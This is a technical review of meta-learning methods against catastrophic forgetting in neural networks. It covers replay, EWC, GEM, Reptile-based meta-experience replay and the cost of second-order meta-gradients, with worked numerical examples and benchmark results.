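# Meta-learning against catastrophic forgetting: replay, learned learning rates and the cost of second-order gradients

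## Background: why learning one task undoes another, and what an outer loop can do about it

Continual learning means training one model on tasks that arrive in sequence, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. A neural network that learns to classify one set of images and then trains on a second set usually loses much of its accuracy on the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One family of remedies comes from meta-learning, or "learning to learn", in which a second process wrapped around ordinary training adjusts the network so that later updates cause less forgetting.

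According to the review by van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But in experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990, simple networks forgot drastically after only a little training on new data. The order of the data causes this forgetting, not a lack of room in the network, since the same network can learn the old and new tasks if their examples are interleaved.

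### What a step on one example does to another

A loss measures how wrong the network is on an example, and its gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Training takes a small step the other way. Write θ for the weights, η for the learning rate (the size of the step), and gᵢ and gⱼ for the gradients of the losses on examples i and j. After a step on example i, the loss on example j is approximately

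Lⱼ(θ − ηgᵢ) ≈ Lⱼ(θ) − η(gᵢ · gⱼ)

So, to first order, the loss on j changes by minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. This approximation is good for small steps but gets worse as they grow.

Suppose a network has two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, and the gradient of its loss on i is gᵢ = (3, 1). If gⱼ = (2, −1), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, and the step on i lowers the loss on j by 0.05 without any training on j. If gⱼ = (−1, 2), the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, and the same step raises the loss on j by 0.01. One such rise is trivial, but a new task brings thousands of steps in similar directions, with no examples of the old task to counteract them.

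*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls it transfer when the dot product of two examples' gradients is positive and interference when it is negative. Both depend on shared weights. If two examples used separate weights, the dot product would be zero, and learning one would neither help nor harm the other. Keeping tasks apart therefore prevents forgetting, but it also prevents tasks from helping each other. Gradient alignment is the more ambitious aim of sharing weights where the gradients agree.

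The mechanism also appears in current language models. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and LLaMA models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on questions the models had got wrong, then retested them on questions they had got right. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they looked at the old questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the third with the most negative dot products, but only 0.9% of the third with dot products closest to zero. The pattern held in nearly every comparison, though a LLaMA model tested on medical questions forgot the two groups at almost the same rate (12.6% and 11.1%), so the dot product does not fully explain forgetting.

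A dot product is also a sum over individual weights. In the conflicting example above, the first weight contributes −3 and the second +2, so a step that moved only the second weight would have helped both examples. Yang and colleagues found that typically between half and three quarters of a model's weights contributed to forgetting, while the rest counteracted it. This leaves some room for treating weights differently.

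### Experience replay

The simplest remedy is experience replay, which keeps a small store of past examples, the replay buffer, and mixes them into training on new data. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tests a version in which each update combines ten new examples with ten drawn at random from the buffer and uses the average of the two gradients. If the gradient is (3, 1) for the new data and (−1, 2) for the old, the average is (1, 1.5). A gradient descent step using this average lowers the new loss by 0.045 and the old loss by 0.02. The same step using the new data alone would lower the new loss by 0.10 but raise the old loss.

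The buffer has to choose what to keep without knowing how long the stream will be. Reservoir sampling solves this. With M slots, the first M examples all go in. After that, the nth example enters with probability M/n and overwrites a slot chosen at random. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose the claim was true one step earlier, when each example had probability M/(n − 1) of being there. The new arrival evicts any particular stored example with probability (M/n) × (1/M) = 1/n, so a stored example survives with probability (n − 1)/n. Multiplying,

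M/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = M/n

which is also the newcomer's chance. The claim holds when the buffer first fills, and so it holds at every later step.

Reservoir sampling gives every example an equal chance of being stored, but the buffer can still end up unbalanced. Suppose 20,000 examples are spread evenly over 20 tasks of ten classes each, and the buffer has 200 slots. On average it holds one example for each combination of task and class, but by chance a little over a third of the combinations will have none. Chaudhry and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. Reservoir sampling worked best overall, but with fewer than about three examples per class it tended to evict early classes altogether, and schemes that reserve slots for each class did better.

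Replay is a harder baseline to beat than its simplicity suggests. In the same experiments, replay with a single stored example per class improved accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points, even though a network might be expected to memorise so small a buffer and learn nothing general from it. Small buffers can also work over longer streams. In reinforcement learning, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) compared buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million experiences over 900 million frames of play, and found slightly more forgetting only with the smallest.

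### Penalising changes, and correcting gradients

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the new task's loss:

new-task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the value of weight i after the old task, λ sets how much the old task matters, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. It approximates the curvature of the old loss near its minimum but needs only first derivatives. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly where the weight matters more. In the original tests on scrambled images of handwritten digits, a network with equally strong penalties on all weights could not learn the second task properly, while one trained with EWC learned it and retained the first. A replication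 by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly worse learning of new tasks.

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) works on the dot product directly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compute a gradient from the stored examples of each past task and compare it with the proposed update. If any dot product is negative, they replace the update with the nearest one for which none is. This requires a gradient for every past task, and often a small optimisation problem, at each step. Averaged GEM (A-GEM), from Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, checks only one gradient r, taken from a random batch of all the old examples. When the new gradient g conflicts with r, the correction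 has a closed form:

g − [(g · r)/(r · r)] r

With g = (3, 1) and r = (−1, 2), this gives (2.8, 1.4), whose dot product with r is zero. To first order, the old loss does not change, and the new loss falls by 0.098 instead of 0.10. A-GEM is orders of magnitude faster than GEM, but it protects only the average over old tasks, so performance on one can get worse while the others improve.

GEM and A-GEM correct each conflict as it arises. Riemer and colleagues object that nothing general carries over from one correction to the next, and the same conflict may recur on the next batch. They prefer to change the network so that fewer conflicts arise.

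### Two loops

The machinery for doing so came from a different problem. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted starting weights from which a network could learn a new task from a handful of examples. Their method, MAML, has two loops. The inner loop copies the weights and takes one or more trial steps on the copy, using data from one task. For a single step,

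θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where α is the inner learning rate and ∇L the gradient of that task's loss. The outer loop then computes a loss at θ′ on further examples, the meta-loss, and works out how it would change if the *original* weights θ were different. That derivative is the meta-gradient. The lasting update is a step against it, applied to θ, and the copy is thrown away. Because θ′ already contains a gradient, the meta-gradient involves second derivatives, which are expensive; a relative of MAML called Reptile avoids them.

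Nothing in this recipe protects old tasks. Finn and colleagues look for weights at which a small change produces a large improvement on a new task, and such weights could just as well be ones at which a small change ruins an old one. What matters for forgetting is the data in the meta-loss. Suppose the trial steps use only the new task, as ordinary training would, and the meta-loss covers stored old examples as well. The old part of the meta-loss after one trial step is then, by the same approximation as before,

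L_old(θ′) ≈ L_old(θ) − α(g_old · g_new)

Making this small means keeping the old loss low and making the dot product large and positive. The inner loop simulates the forgetting that is about to happen, and the outer loop moves the starting weights to where the simulated updates do less harm. In *La-MAML*, Gupta, Yadav and Paull (2020) use this near-equivalence to argue that learning a good starting point and learning good weights for continual learning are almost the same problem.

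However, the outer loop can align gradients only on examples it has, and the benefit depends on that alignment carrying over to data that has not yet arrived. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge this, and only experiments can show how well the alignment carries over. Some methods give the outer loop more to learn from by training it in advance on many simulated task streams. Son, Lee and Kim (2023), in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, use the term "meta-continual learning" only for these methods, to distinguish them from methods that run both loops on the single stream they must learn.

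### How researchers measure forgetting

Retained accuracy (RA) is the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. Backward transfer and interference (BTI) is the average change in a task's accuracy from when the network finishes learning it to the end of training. A strongly negative BTI means forgetting.

Either number can mislead on its own. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that learned only the first. BTI can mislead more badly, since a network that never learned a task has nothing to forget. In Riemer and colleagues' tests on rotated digits, EWC finished with higher retained accuracy than plain training (58.0% against 53.4%) despite a much worse BTI (−20.4 against −5.4). EWC had more accuracy to lose because it had learned each task much better in the first place (78.4% against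 58.8%).

Researchers still use these measures on language models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary sequential training of a Qwen3 model produced a backward transfer of −18.5 percentage points. Training on medical questions alone lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 32.5 points.

### Settings and benchmarks

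In the single-pass setting, the learner may make several updates on each batch of new data before it is gone for good. In the multiple-pass setting, the learner can go over the current task's data repeatedly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that going from one pass to five cut a plain network's final accuracy on rotated digits from 53% to 43%, because it forgot more. With the tasks shuffled together, the same change raised accuracy from 83% to 89%. Results from the two settings are therefore not comparable.

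It also matters whether the network is given the task's identity at test time. Suppose it learns to tell pianos from guitars, then saxophones from violins. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which pair an image comes from and chooses within that pair. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all four instruments, which includes distinguishing instruments from different pairs that it never saw together. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) adds an intermediate case, domain-incremental learning, where the network isn't told the task but the possible answers are the same for every task.

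Six benchmarks recur in this literature. The first three use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What changes between tasks | Task named at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Rotations | 20, with 1,000 examples each | The angle of the digits, from 0 to 180 degrees | No |
| MNIST Permutations | 20, with 1,000 examples each | A fixed scrambling of the pixels | No |
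| Many Permutations | 100, with 200 examples each | A fixed scrambling of the pixels | No |
| Omniglot | 50 | The alphabet of handwritten characters | Yes |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20, with five classes each | The classes of object | Yes |
| Split TinyImageNet | 40, with five classes each | The classes of object | Yes |

The two photographic benchmarks at the bottom of the table have images that are harder to classify, but they are easier in one respect because the network never has to distinguish classes from different tasks. Random guessing would score 20% on them and 10% on the digits.

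The older methods leave plenty of room for improvement. On CIFAR-100 with up to ten passes and a buffer of 200 examples, Gupta and colleagues measured a retained accuracy of 59.7% for replay, 62.8% for GEM and 58.4% for A-GEM. A network trained on all the tasks shuffled together reached 85.6%. Small buffers hurt GEM in particular. On MNIST Permutations, Riemer and colleagues found that cutting GEM's buffer from 5,120 examples to 200 lowered its accuracy from 83.0% to 55.4%, the same as plain training with no buffer.

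## Meta-experience replay: aligning gradients without second derivatives

Meta-experience replay (MER), the method that Riemer and colleagues propose, combines experience replay with meta-learning so that gradients conflict less often. Ideally, it would find weights that minimise, averaged over random pairs of examples i and j,

Lᵢ + Lⱼ − λ(gᵢ · gⱼ)

The last term rewards gradient alignment, and λ sets how much it counts.

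Gradient descent on this objective needs the gradient of the dot product, which is

∇(gᵢ · gⱼ) = Hᵢgⱼ + Hⱼgᵢ

Here Hᵢ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on example i, which describes how gᵢ changes with the weights. It has an entry for every pair of weights. Even the small network in Riemer and colleagues' digit experiments has about 90,000 weights, so its Hessian has about eight billion entries. Software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector without writing out the matrix, but this still takes extra time and memory. MER uses Reptile to get roughly the same term from ordinary gradient steps.

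### How ordinary steps can align gradients

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, designed Reptile, like MAML, to find good starting weights for new tasks. Reptile takes k ordinary gradient steps from the current weights θ, arriving at θ̃, and then moves only a fraction ε of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

With k = 1 this is just ordinary training with a smaller learning rate. With more steps, something else happens. Take two batches, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of their losses at the starting weights. A step on batch 1 leads to θ − αg₁. The gradient of batch 2 has changed slightly by then, and a Taylor expansion gives its new value as approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁. After both steps the weights are at

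θ − α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁

If batch 2 comes first, the last term is α²H₁g₂ instead. When both orders are equally likely, the average of the two is

(α²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = (α²/2)∇(g₁ · g₂)

This is a small step uphill on the dot product, and nobody had to compute a second derivative to take it.

A network with a single weight x shows the size of the effect. Suppose x = 2, α = 0.1, and the losses on the two batches are ½(x − 1)² and (3/2)(x + 1)². Their gradients are x − 1 and 3(x + 1), which are 1 and 9 at x = 2. A single step on the sum of the gradients would take x to 1.00. Separate steps take it to 1.03 if batch 1 comes first and to 1.09 if batch 2 does. The average is 1.06, a shift of 0.06 from the single step. The formula gives the same shift, because the product of the gradients, 3(x² − 1), has a slope of 12 at x = 2, and α²/2 is 0.005.

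Part of this shift comes from taking two steps instead of one. Two steps on the average of the two losses, also with α = 0.1, would end at 1.10. The alternating steps end slightly lower, at a point where the two gradients differ by 6.12 instead of 6.20. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, prove more generally that, compared with the same number of steps on the average loss, sequential steps on separate batches also push the weights toward places where the batches' gradients vary less. Large batches lose most of this effect because averaging within a batch hides the differences between examples.

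The derivation assumes that the total step is small and that the batches come from the same distribution in random order. The step has to be small because the Taylor expansion ignores higher-order terms, and Nichol and colleagues warn that it holds only for small αk. The second assumption fails in a stream of tasks, where the old examples always come before the new ones. This leaves only the term H_new g_old, which is not the gradient of any dot product. Replay largely fixes the problem, since a buffer filled by reservoir sampling is a random sample of everything seen so far.

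Nichol and colleagues point out that ordinary stochastic gradient descent produces the alignment term automatically, without interpolation. Interpolation changes the balance between this term and the main one. Halving the learning rate halves the main term and quarters the alignment term, whereas moving only halfway to θ̃ halves both. Reptile can therefore take large trial steps, which give alignment more weight, and keep only a little of the movement.

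### The algorithm

MER receives examples one at a time. For each new example, it does the following:

1. It forms s batches, each containing the new example and k − 1 examples drawn at random from the buffer.
2. It saves a copy of the current weights.
3. It goes through the first batch one example at a time, taking an ordinary gradient step with learning rate α on each.
4. It moves the weights to a point a fraction β of the way from where the batch started to where it ended. This is the within-batch interpolation.
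5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other batches, starting each one where the last left off.
6. It moves the weights to a point a fraction γ of the way from the copy saved in step 2 to where they are now. This is the across-batch interpolation.
7. It offers the new example to the buffer by reservoir sampling.

The steps use single examples because this gives alignment the most weight. Taking 11 examples one at a time gives 11 losses and 55 pairs of gradients to align, while averaging them in one batch gives no pairs.

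On MNIST Rotations with a buffer of 200, MER worked best with five batches of 11 examples, α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and γ = 1. With these settings, it took 55 gradient steps for every new example and kept 1% of the movement from each batch. With a buffer of 5,120, the best settings took 1,010 steps per new example. Riemer and colleagues fixed γ at 1 in all the supervised experiments with this version of MER, so the across-batch interpolation had no effect.

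These settings may also violate the assumption that the total step is small. Eleven steps at a learning rate of 0.1 add up to 1.1, and the 101 steps at 0.03 in each of the larger batches add up to about 3. Whether that is small depends on the curvature of the loss, but the higher-order terms are probably not negligible. Riemer and colleagues suspect that these terms disturb learning when they accumulate across batches, and that this is one reason a small β helps.

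### Results on digits, alphabets and games

The main tests used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST Rotations and MNIST Permutations. With a buffer of 5,120, MER beat GEM by about two points on both. The difference was much larger with a buffer of 200, where MER retained 77.42% on Rotations against GEM's 67.38%, and 73.46% on Permutations against 55.42%. On Many Permutations, with a buffer of 500, MER scored 47.40% and GEM scored 32.14%.

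Part of MER's advantage came from learning each task better initially. On Permutations with the large buffer, MER had a slightly worse BTI than GEM (−0.86 against +2.56) but still finished ahead, because its accuracy just after training on a task was 86.36%, compared with GEM's 80.46%. With 200 slots, MER was ahead on both BTI and accuracy just after training.

The most striking result was on Omniglot, where the learner sees each alphabet one character at a time, so even the data within a task are not shuffled. With a buffer of 5,120 examples, MER had a retained accuracy of 75.23% and GEM 18.03%. GEM stores the most recent examples, which works poorly when they all show the same few characters, and the solver for its optimisation problem often failed. Plain training without a buffer retained 4.36%, and taking up to 100 steps on each new example never raised that above 5.5%. But the best setting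 for MER on Omniglot was β = γ = 1, which removes both kinds of interpolation and leaves replay with 130 single-example steps per new example. Those sequential steps may still have aligned the gradients, but the result can't be credited to Reptile's update.

Riemer and colleagues also measured alignment directly. They kept a full history of the stream, separate from the replay buffer, and compared the gradient of each new example with those of five random past examples. For plain replay, the average dot product over training was −0.57 on Permutations, −1.65 on Rotations and −1.28 on Many Permutations. For MER, it was +0.04, +0.02 and +0.13. On average, new examples interfered with old ones under plain replay and helped very slightly under MER. The change of sign is clear, but the size of the change is hard to interpret because a dot product also depends on the lengths of the gradients.

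The last experiments used two simple video games, Catcher, in which the player moves a basket to catch falling pellets, and Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Each game had six tasks, with the pellets getting faster or the gaps narrower every 25,000 frames. The baseline was a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each possible action, with an ordinary replay buffer. As the pellets in Catcher sped up, the baseline lost much of its ability to catch slow ones, while the same network with MER forgot little or nothing. In Flappy Bird, the MER agent reached the game's top medal on the first task while training on the third.

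These results may come from how much the MER agent learned per frame. It took 17 single-example steps and kept 30% of the movement, using the same learning rate as the baseline. If the baseline averaged the gradients in its batch, as is usual, MER moved its weights up to five times as far on each frame. That would fit with MER also doing better on the first task, before there was anything to forget. Reservoir sampling does not explain the results, because adding it to the baseline made the baseline worse.

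### How much of the gain comes from meta-learning

MER differs from GEM in several ways at once, so its lead over GEM does not show what meta-learning contributes. Riemer and colleagues' ablations help to separate the causes. They gave GEM a reservoir-sampled buffer, and they ran plain replay, which takes one averaged step per new example. They also tried two cheaper variants of MER that use a single batch, one of which treats the new example like any other while the other gives it a higher learning rate. With a buffer of 200, the retained accuracies were:

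| Method | Rotations (%) | Permutations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| GEM with reservoir sampling | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| Plain replay | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| MER, one batch, new example treated like the rest | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| MER, one batch, higher learning rate for the new example | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| MER, several batches | 77.4 | 73.5 |

On Permutations, 13.5 of the 18 points between GEM and MER come from the choice of buffer. MER leads plain replay by 3.9 points on Permutations and 6.7 on Rotations. Runs with 25 new random seeds gave almost the same leads (3.7 and 6.6), so the leads are real. With a buffer of 5,120, they shrink to between one and two points.

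Extra computation does not seem to explain MER's advantage over plain replay. On Rotations, MER took 55 steps per example where plain replay took one, but after interpolation all 55 moved the weights about as far as one averaged step with a learning rate of 0.055, and plain replay used 0.1. On Permutations, the MER variant with the higher learning rate processed only six examples per update and still beat plain replay, which processed 11. Plain replay also seems unable to make good use of extra steps. *A simple but strong baseline for online continual learning* (2022) reports that ten replay updates per incoming batch caused severe overfitting to the buffer, so the benefit of repetition was quite limited.

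The weight on the new example is harder to rule out as an explanation. On Permutations, the two one-batch variants both drew five stored examples and had the same overall learning rate after interpolation. The one that doubled the rate for the new example, and put it at a random place in the batch instead of at the end, scored 2.9 points higher. No ablation gives plain replay a similar boost. On Rotations this explanation works less well, since the new example had the same relative weight, one eleventh, in plain replay as in the two best versions of MER. Drawing more stored examples doesn't explain the difference either, since plain replay with 50 of them, balanced across tasks, reached only 70.8%. So most of the gain on Rotations probably comes from the sequential steps, the interpolation, or both.

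Gradient alignment is a weaker explanation for the accuracy gains than the dot products suggest. Riemer and colleagues measured the dot products on the variant that treats the new example like the rest. The average dot product changed sign on all three benchmarks, but the variant gained less than one point of accuracy over plain replay on Permutations and Many Permutations at every buffer size, and between 1.1 and 3.0 points on Rotations.

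Interpolation may also help by reducing noise in the weights. Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, proposed nearly the same update for ordinary training, with no sequence of tasks. They argue that large steps on random batches make the weights jitter, and that moving only part of the way averages the jitter out. For a simplified quadratic loss with noise, they prove that this leaves less variance in the weights than plain gradient descent at the same learning rate. Single-example steps are especially noisy, so MER should benefit from this smoothing whether or not it aligns any gradients. The two explanations are compatible. To separate them, one could run MER's single-example steps with the learning rate cut to αβ and no interpolation, which would move the weights equally far but favor alignment much less. The published ablations don't include this run.

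### Plain replay with tiny buffers

Chaudhry and colleagues compared MER with plain replay on harder images in their study of tiny buffers. On Split CIFAR-100 with one stored example per class, retained accuracy was 56.2% for replay with slots reserved for each class and 49.7% for MER. With 13 examples per class, MER reached 62.6%, while replay with reservoir sampling reached 68.5%, as good as training on all the tasks together for a single pass (68.3%). On a benchmark of bird species with one example per class, replay reached 65.0% and MER 55.4%.

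However, to make the number of updates comparable, they had cut MER to one inner step for each Reptile update. Reptile with one inner step is ordinary training, so this is a weak test of alignment. Even in this form, MER beat every version of replay by about 1.5 points on Permuted MNIST with five or 15 examples per class. Plain replay is probably the better choice when compute allows only one step per batch, but MER in full has arguably not been tested on these images.

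The same study helps to explain why a tiny buffer works. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on one set of digits until it reached 85% accuracy, and stored ten images, one of each digit. Further training on those ten alone cut its accuracy on the first task to 40%. They then trained it on the ten together with a second task, in which the digits had a different rotation. The network still memorised the stored images perfectly, but its accuracy on the rest of the first task depended on the new data. When the two tasks differed by 10 degrees, accuracy on the first was 86.2% after 1,000 new examples and 91.6% after 20,000. When they differed by 90 degrees, it was 69.4% and then 33.4%. Related new data keep the network from fitting only the stored images, but unrelated data can reduce accuracy below the level reached by training on those images alone.

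Task length also matters for MER's results. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) argue that allowing only 1,000 examples per task rewards methods for learning quickly from little data, and that this is easy to mistake for remembering. MER's results on Permutations with the large buffer are consistent with this argument. When Buzzega and colleagues used full datasets, several methods that had beaten plain replay on the short tasks no longer did so consistently. They could not include MER because it was too slow. They put its training time at 300 hours on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks with 50 passes over each, compared with about 2.5 hours for their own method, a form of replay that also stores the network's earlier outputs.

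Most of that time is spent on single-example steps, which make poor use of hardware built to process many examples at once. The interpolation takes almost no time. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which treats Reptile and Lookahead as the same procedure, therefore keeps the interpolation and drops the single-example steps. It moves the weights a tenth of the way after every 500 ordinary batches.

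## The second-order meta-gradient: where it comes from and what it costs

MER gets its alignment term from ordinary gradient steps, but only if old and new examples arrive in random order. Methods modelled on MAML instead differentiate through the inner loop, which produces the term whatever the order of the data. This requires second derivatives, which take extra time and memory to compute and can make training unstable.

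### Differentiating through the inner loop

Call the starting weights θ₀, and let the inner loop take k steps on a loss L:

θⱼ₊₁ = θⱼ − α∇L(θⱼ)

The outer loop computes the meta-loss at the final weights θₖ, where its gradient is gₖ. To see how the meta-loss depends on the starting weights, suppose the weights before step j + 1 had differed by a small vector δ. The gradient ∇L(θⱼ) would have differed by about Hⱼδ, where Hⱼ is the Hessian of L at θⱼ, and so the weights after the step would have differed by δ − αHⱼδ. Each inner step therefore multiplies a small displacement by I − αHⱼ, where I is the identity matrix. By the chain rule,

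meta-gradient = (I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) ··· (I − αHₖ₋₁) gₖ

The factor from the last inner step acts on gₖ first, and the factor from the first step acts last.

With one inner step on new data and a meta-loss on old data, this formula contains the alignment term. After the step, the gradient of the old loss is approximately g_old − αH_old g_new. Multiplying this by I − αH_new and ignoring terms in α² gives

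g_old − α(H_old g_new + H_new g_old) = g_old − α∇(g_old · g_new)

The first-order approximation leaves out the factor I − αH_new, so it loses the term H_new g_old. It keeps H_old g_new because it still computes the old gradient after the inner step. Reptile on tasks in a fixed order also keeps only one of the two terms.

The one-weight example used for Reptile shows how much this can matter. It has x = 2, α = 0.1, a new-task loss of ½(x − 1)² and an old-task loss of (3/2)(x + 1)². The inner step moves x to 1.9, where the old-task gradient is 8.7 instead of 9. The new-task loss has a curvature of 1, so the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and the exact meta-gradient is 0.9 × 8.7 = 7.83. The formula above gives nearly the same answer, 9 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8. The first-order approximation gives 8.7, which includes only about a quarter of the correction from 9 to 7.83.

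### How the factors shrink or magnify a gradient

Suppose α = 0.1 and a network has two weights. The Hessian H of the inner loss is diag(8, 0.5), so the curvature is 8 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. The factor I − αH is then diag(0.2, 0.95), and it turns a gradient of (1, 1) into (0.2, 0.95).

The first component shrinks because the inner step mostly undoes any change to that weight. On a quadratic loss with curvature 8, the step takes the weight 80% of the way to the minimum from wherever it starts, so only 20% of a change in its starting value survives. After five steps, 0.03% of a change survives in the first weight and 77% in the second. The exact meta-gradient is therefore concentrated in directions that training on the new task will change little, while the first-order approximation treats both directions equally.

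The factors can also magnify the gradient. If the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 25 (the curvature along one of its principal directions), the factor in that direction is −1.5, and ten steps multiply the gradient by about 58. Any eigenvalue above 2/α, which is 20 here, magnifies the gradient, and so does any negative eigenvalue. For example, an eigenvalue of −5 gives a factor of +1.5, which also multiplies the gradient by about 58 over ten steps, but without flipping its sign at each step.

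On a fixed quadratic loss with an eigenvalue of 25, the inner loop itself would diverge, since each step would overshoot the minimum and land 1.5 times as far away on the other side. In a real network the curvature changes from step to step, so the weights can cross a sharp region for a few steps and recover. The meta-gradient still contains the factors from those steps.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, ran into this problem with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their models take gradient steps on the text as they read it, and an outer loop trains the starting weights so that these steps help. With one step per token (a word or piece of a word), the meta-gradient could easily explode by chance, probably because a single token can produce much sharper curvature than an average over many. Tandon and colleagues chose one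 step per roughly 1,000 tokens. Larger batches made the model's predictions worse, and smaller ones were difficult to experiment with because they were unstable and used the hardware poorly. Even at this batch size, reading 128,000 tokens takes 128 inner steps.

### Hessian-vector products

The meta-gradient needs only products of Hessians with vectors, so programs can avoid storing a full Hessian, which for a model with 10 million weights would have 10¹⁴ entries and fill about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Programs start with v = gₖ, compute Hₖ₋₁v, subtract α times the result from v, and repeat with the previous step's Hessian.

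The product itself comes from differentiating twice:

Hv = ∇(∇L · v), with v held constant

The dot product in brackets is a single number, so computing its gradient takes a modest multiple of the work needed for an ordinary gradient. Take L = x²y at the point x = 1, y = 2, with v = (1, 3). The gradient of L is (2xy, x²), and its dot product with v is 2xy + 3x². Differentiating that gives (2y + 6x, 2x), which is (10, 2) at this point. Multiplying v by the full Hessian, whose rows are (4, 2) and (2, 0), gives the same answer.

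*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes three practical ways to organise the calculation, built from two kinds of automatic differentiation. Reverse mode, which is ordinary backpropagation, runs a calculation forward, stores the intermediate values, and then works backward through them. Forward mode tracks how fast each number changes in one chosen direction as the calculation runs, and it doesn't need to store the intermediate values. Most software applies reverse mode twice. Another way is to run forward mode through the gradient calculation in the direction v, which gives Hv because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes in that direction.

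In the forward version, the program computes the rate of change ab′ + a′b alongside each multiplication ab in the gradient calculation, so one multiplication becomes three. A Hessian-vector product therefore takes about as much computation as three gradients, including the ordinary gradient.

### Counting time and memory

With five inner steps, the first-order meta-gradient takes six gradient computations, five inner and one outer. The exact version also needs five Hessian-vector products. Each takes about as much arithmetic as two gradients if the program has kept the intermediate values from the inner step, or three if it has to recompute them. The exact version therefore takes the equivalent of 16 to 21 gradients, roughly three times as much arithmetic as the first-order version.

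Memory can be a bigger problem. The backward pass runs from the last inner step to the first, so the program has to keep the computation graph of every step, including the activations (the network's intermediate values). Memory use therefore grows in proportion to k. The first-order version can discard each graph as soon as it has taken the step.

Checkpointing saves some of this memory but takes more time. The program stores only the weights and the optimiser's state at each inner step, and recomputes the activations when the backward pass reaches that step. Suppose the activations for one step take 10 gigabytes and the weights and optimiser state take 1. Eight inner steps then need 88 gigabytes without checkpointing and 18 with it. The saving is usually large because, as Kemaev and colleagues note, activations tend to take up much more memory than weights. They also point out that in large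 models a single inner step typically fills the available memory.

### Measured costs

The arithmetic can understate the slowdown. In *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026) timed first-order and exact training on diffusion models, which produce images or robot actions by gradually removing noise. The models had 37 and 83 million weights. With one inner step, first-order training ran at about five iterations per second and exact training at about one, about a fivefold slowdown. The count above gives two gradients against four or five, a slowdown of only 2 to 2.5 times. The other factor of two probably comes from software and hardware that handle second derivatives less efficiently.

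Wang and colleagues compared their own method, which combines replay with an EWC-style penalty, with two meta-learning methods. They considered exact meta-gradients impractical at this scale and used first-order versions of the meta-learning methods. Even these took about 29 and 41 hours on a sequence of ten robot tasks, while replay alone took about 22.

For language models, memory is often the tighter limit. In *PERK*, Chen, Romanou and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to learn a document's contents in four inner steps and then answer questions without being given the document again. On a GPU with 93 gigabytes of memory, they could differentiate through all four steps only for documents of about 1,000 tokens, even though the inner loop updated only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. Kemaev and colleagues found that, from about a billion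 parameters upward, the standard way of computing exact meta-gradients would need more than ten times the memory of any available device.

### Dropping the Hessian terms

Several methods make the meta-gradient easier to compute, and most of them approximate the product of factors. The table applies three approximations to the two-weight example, with α = 0.1, five inner steps and a constant Hessian. The last two columns give the number by which each method multiplies the final gradient.

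| Method | Hessian-vector products | Sharp direction (curvature 8) | Flat direction (curvature 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.774 |
| First-order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated to the last two steps | 2 | 0.04 | 0.903 |
| Binomial, up to products of two Hessians | 8, in two parallel rounds | 3.4 | 0.775 |

The first-order approximation, which drops the second-derivative terms, is the oldest and simplest. Finn and colleagues tried it with MAML in 2017 and got almost the same accuracy as with the full meta-gradient on few-shot image classification, where a network has to learn new classes from a handful of examples. This result is one reason later researchers have felt comfortable leaving those terms out.

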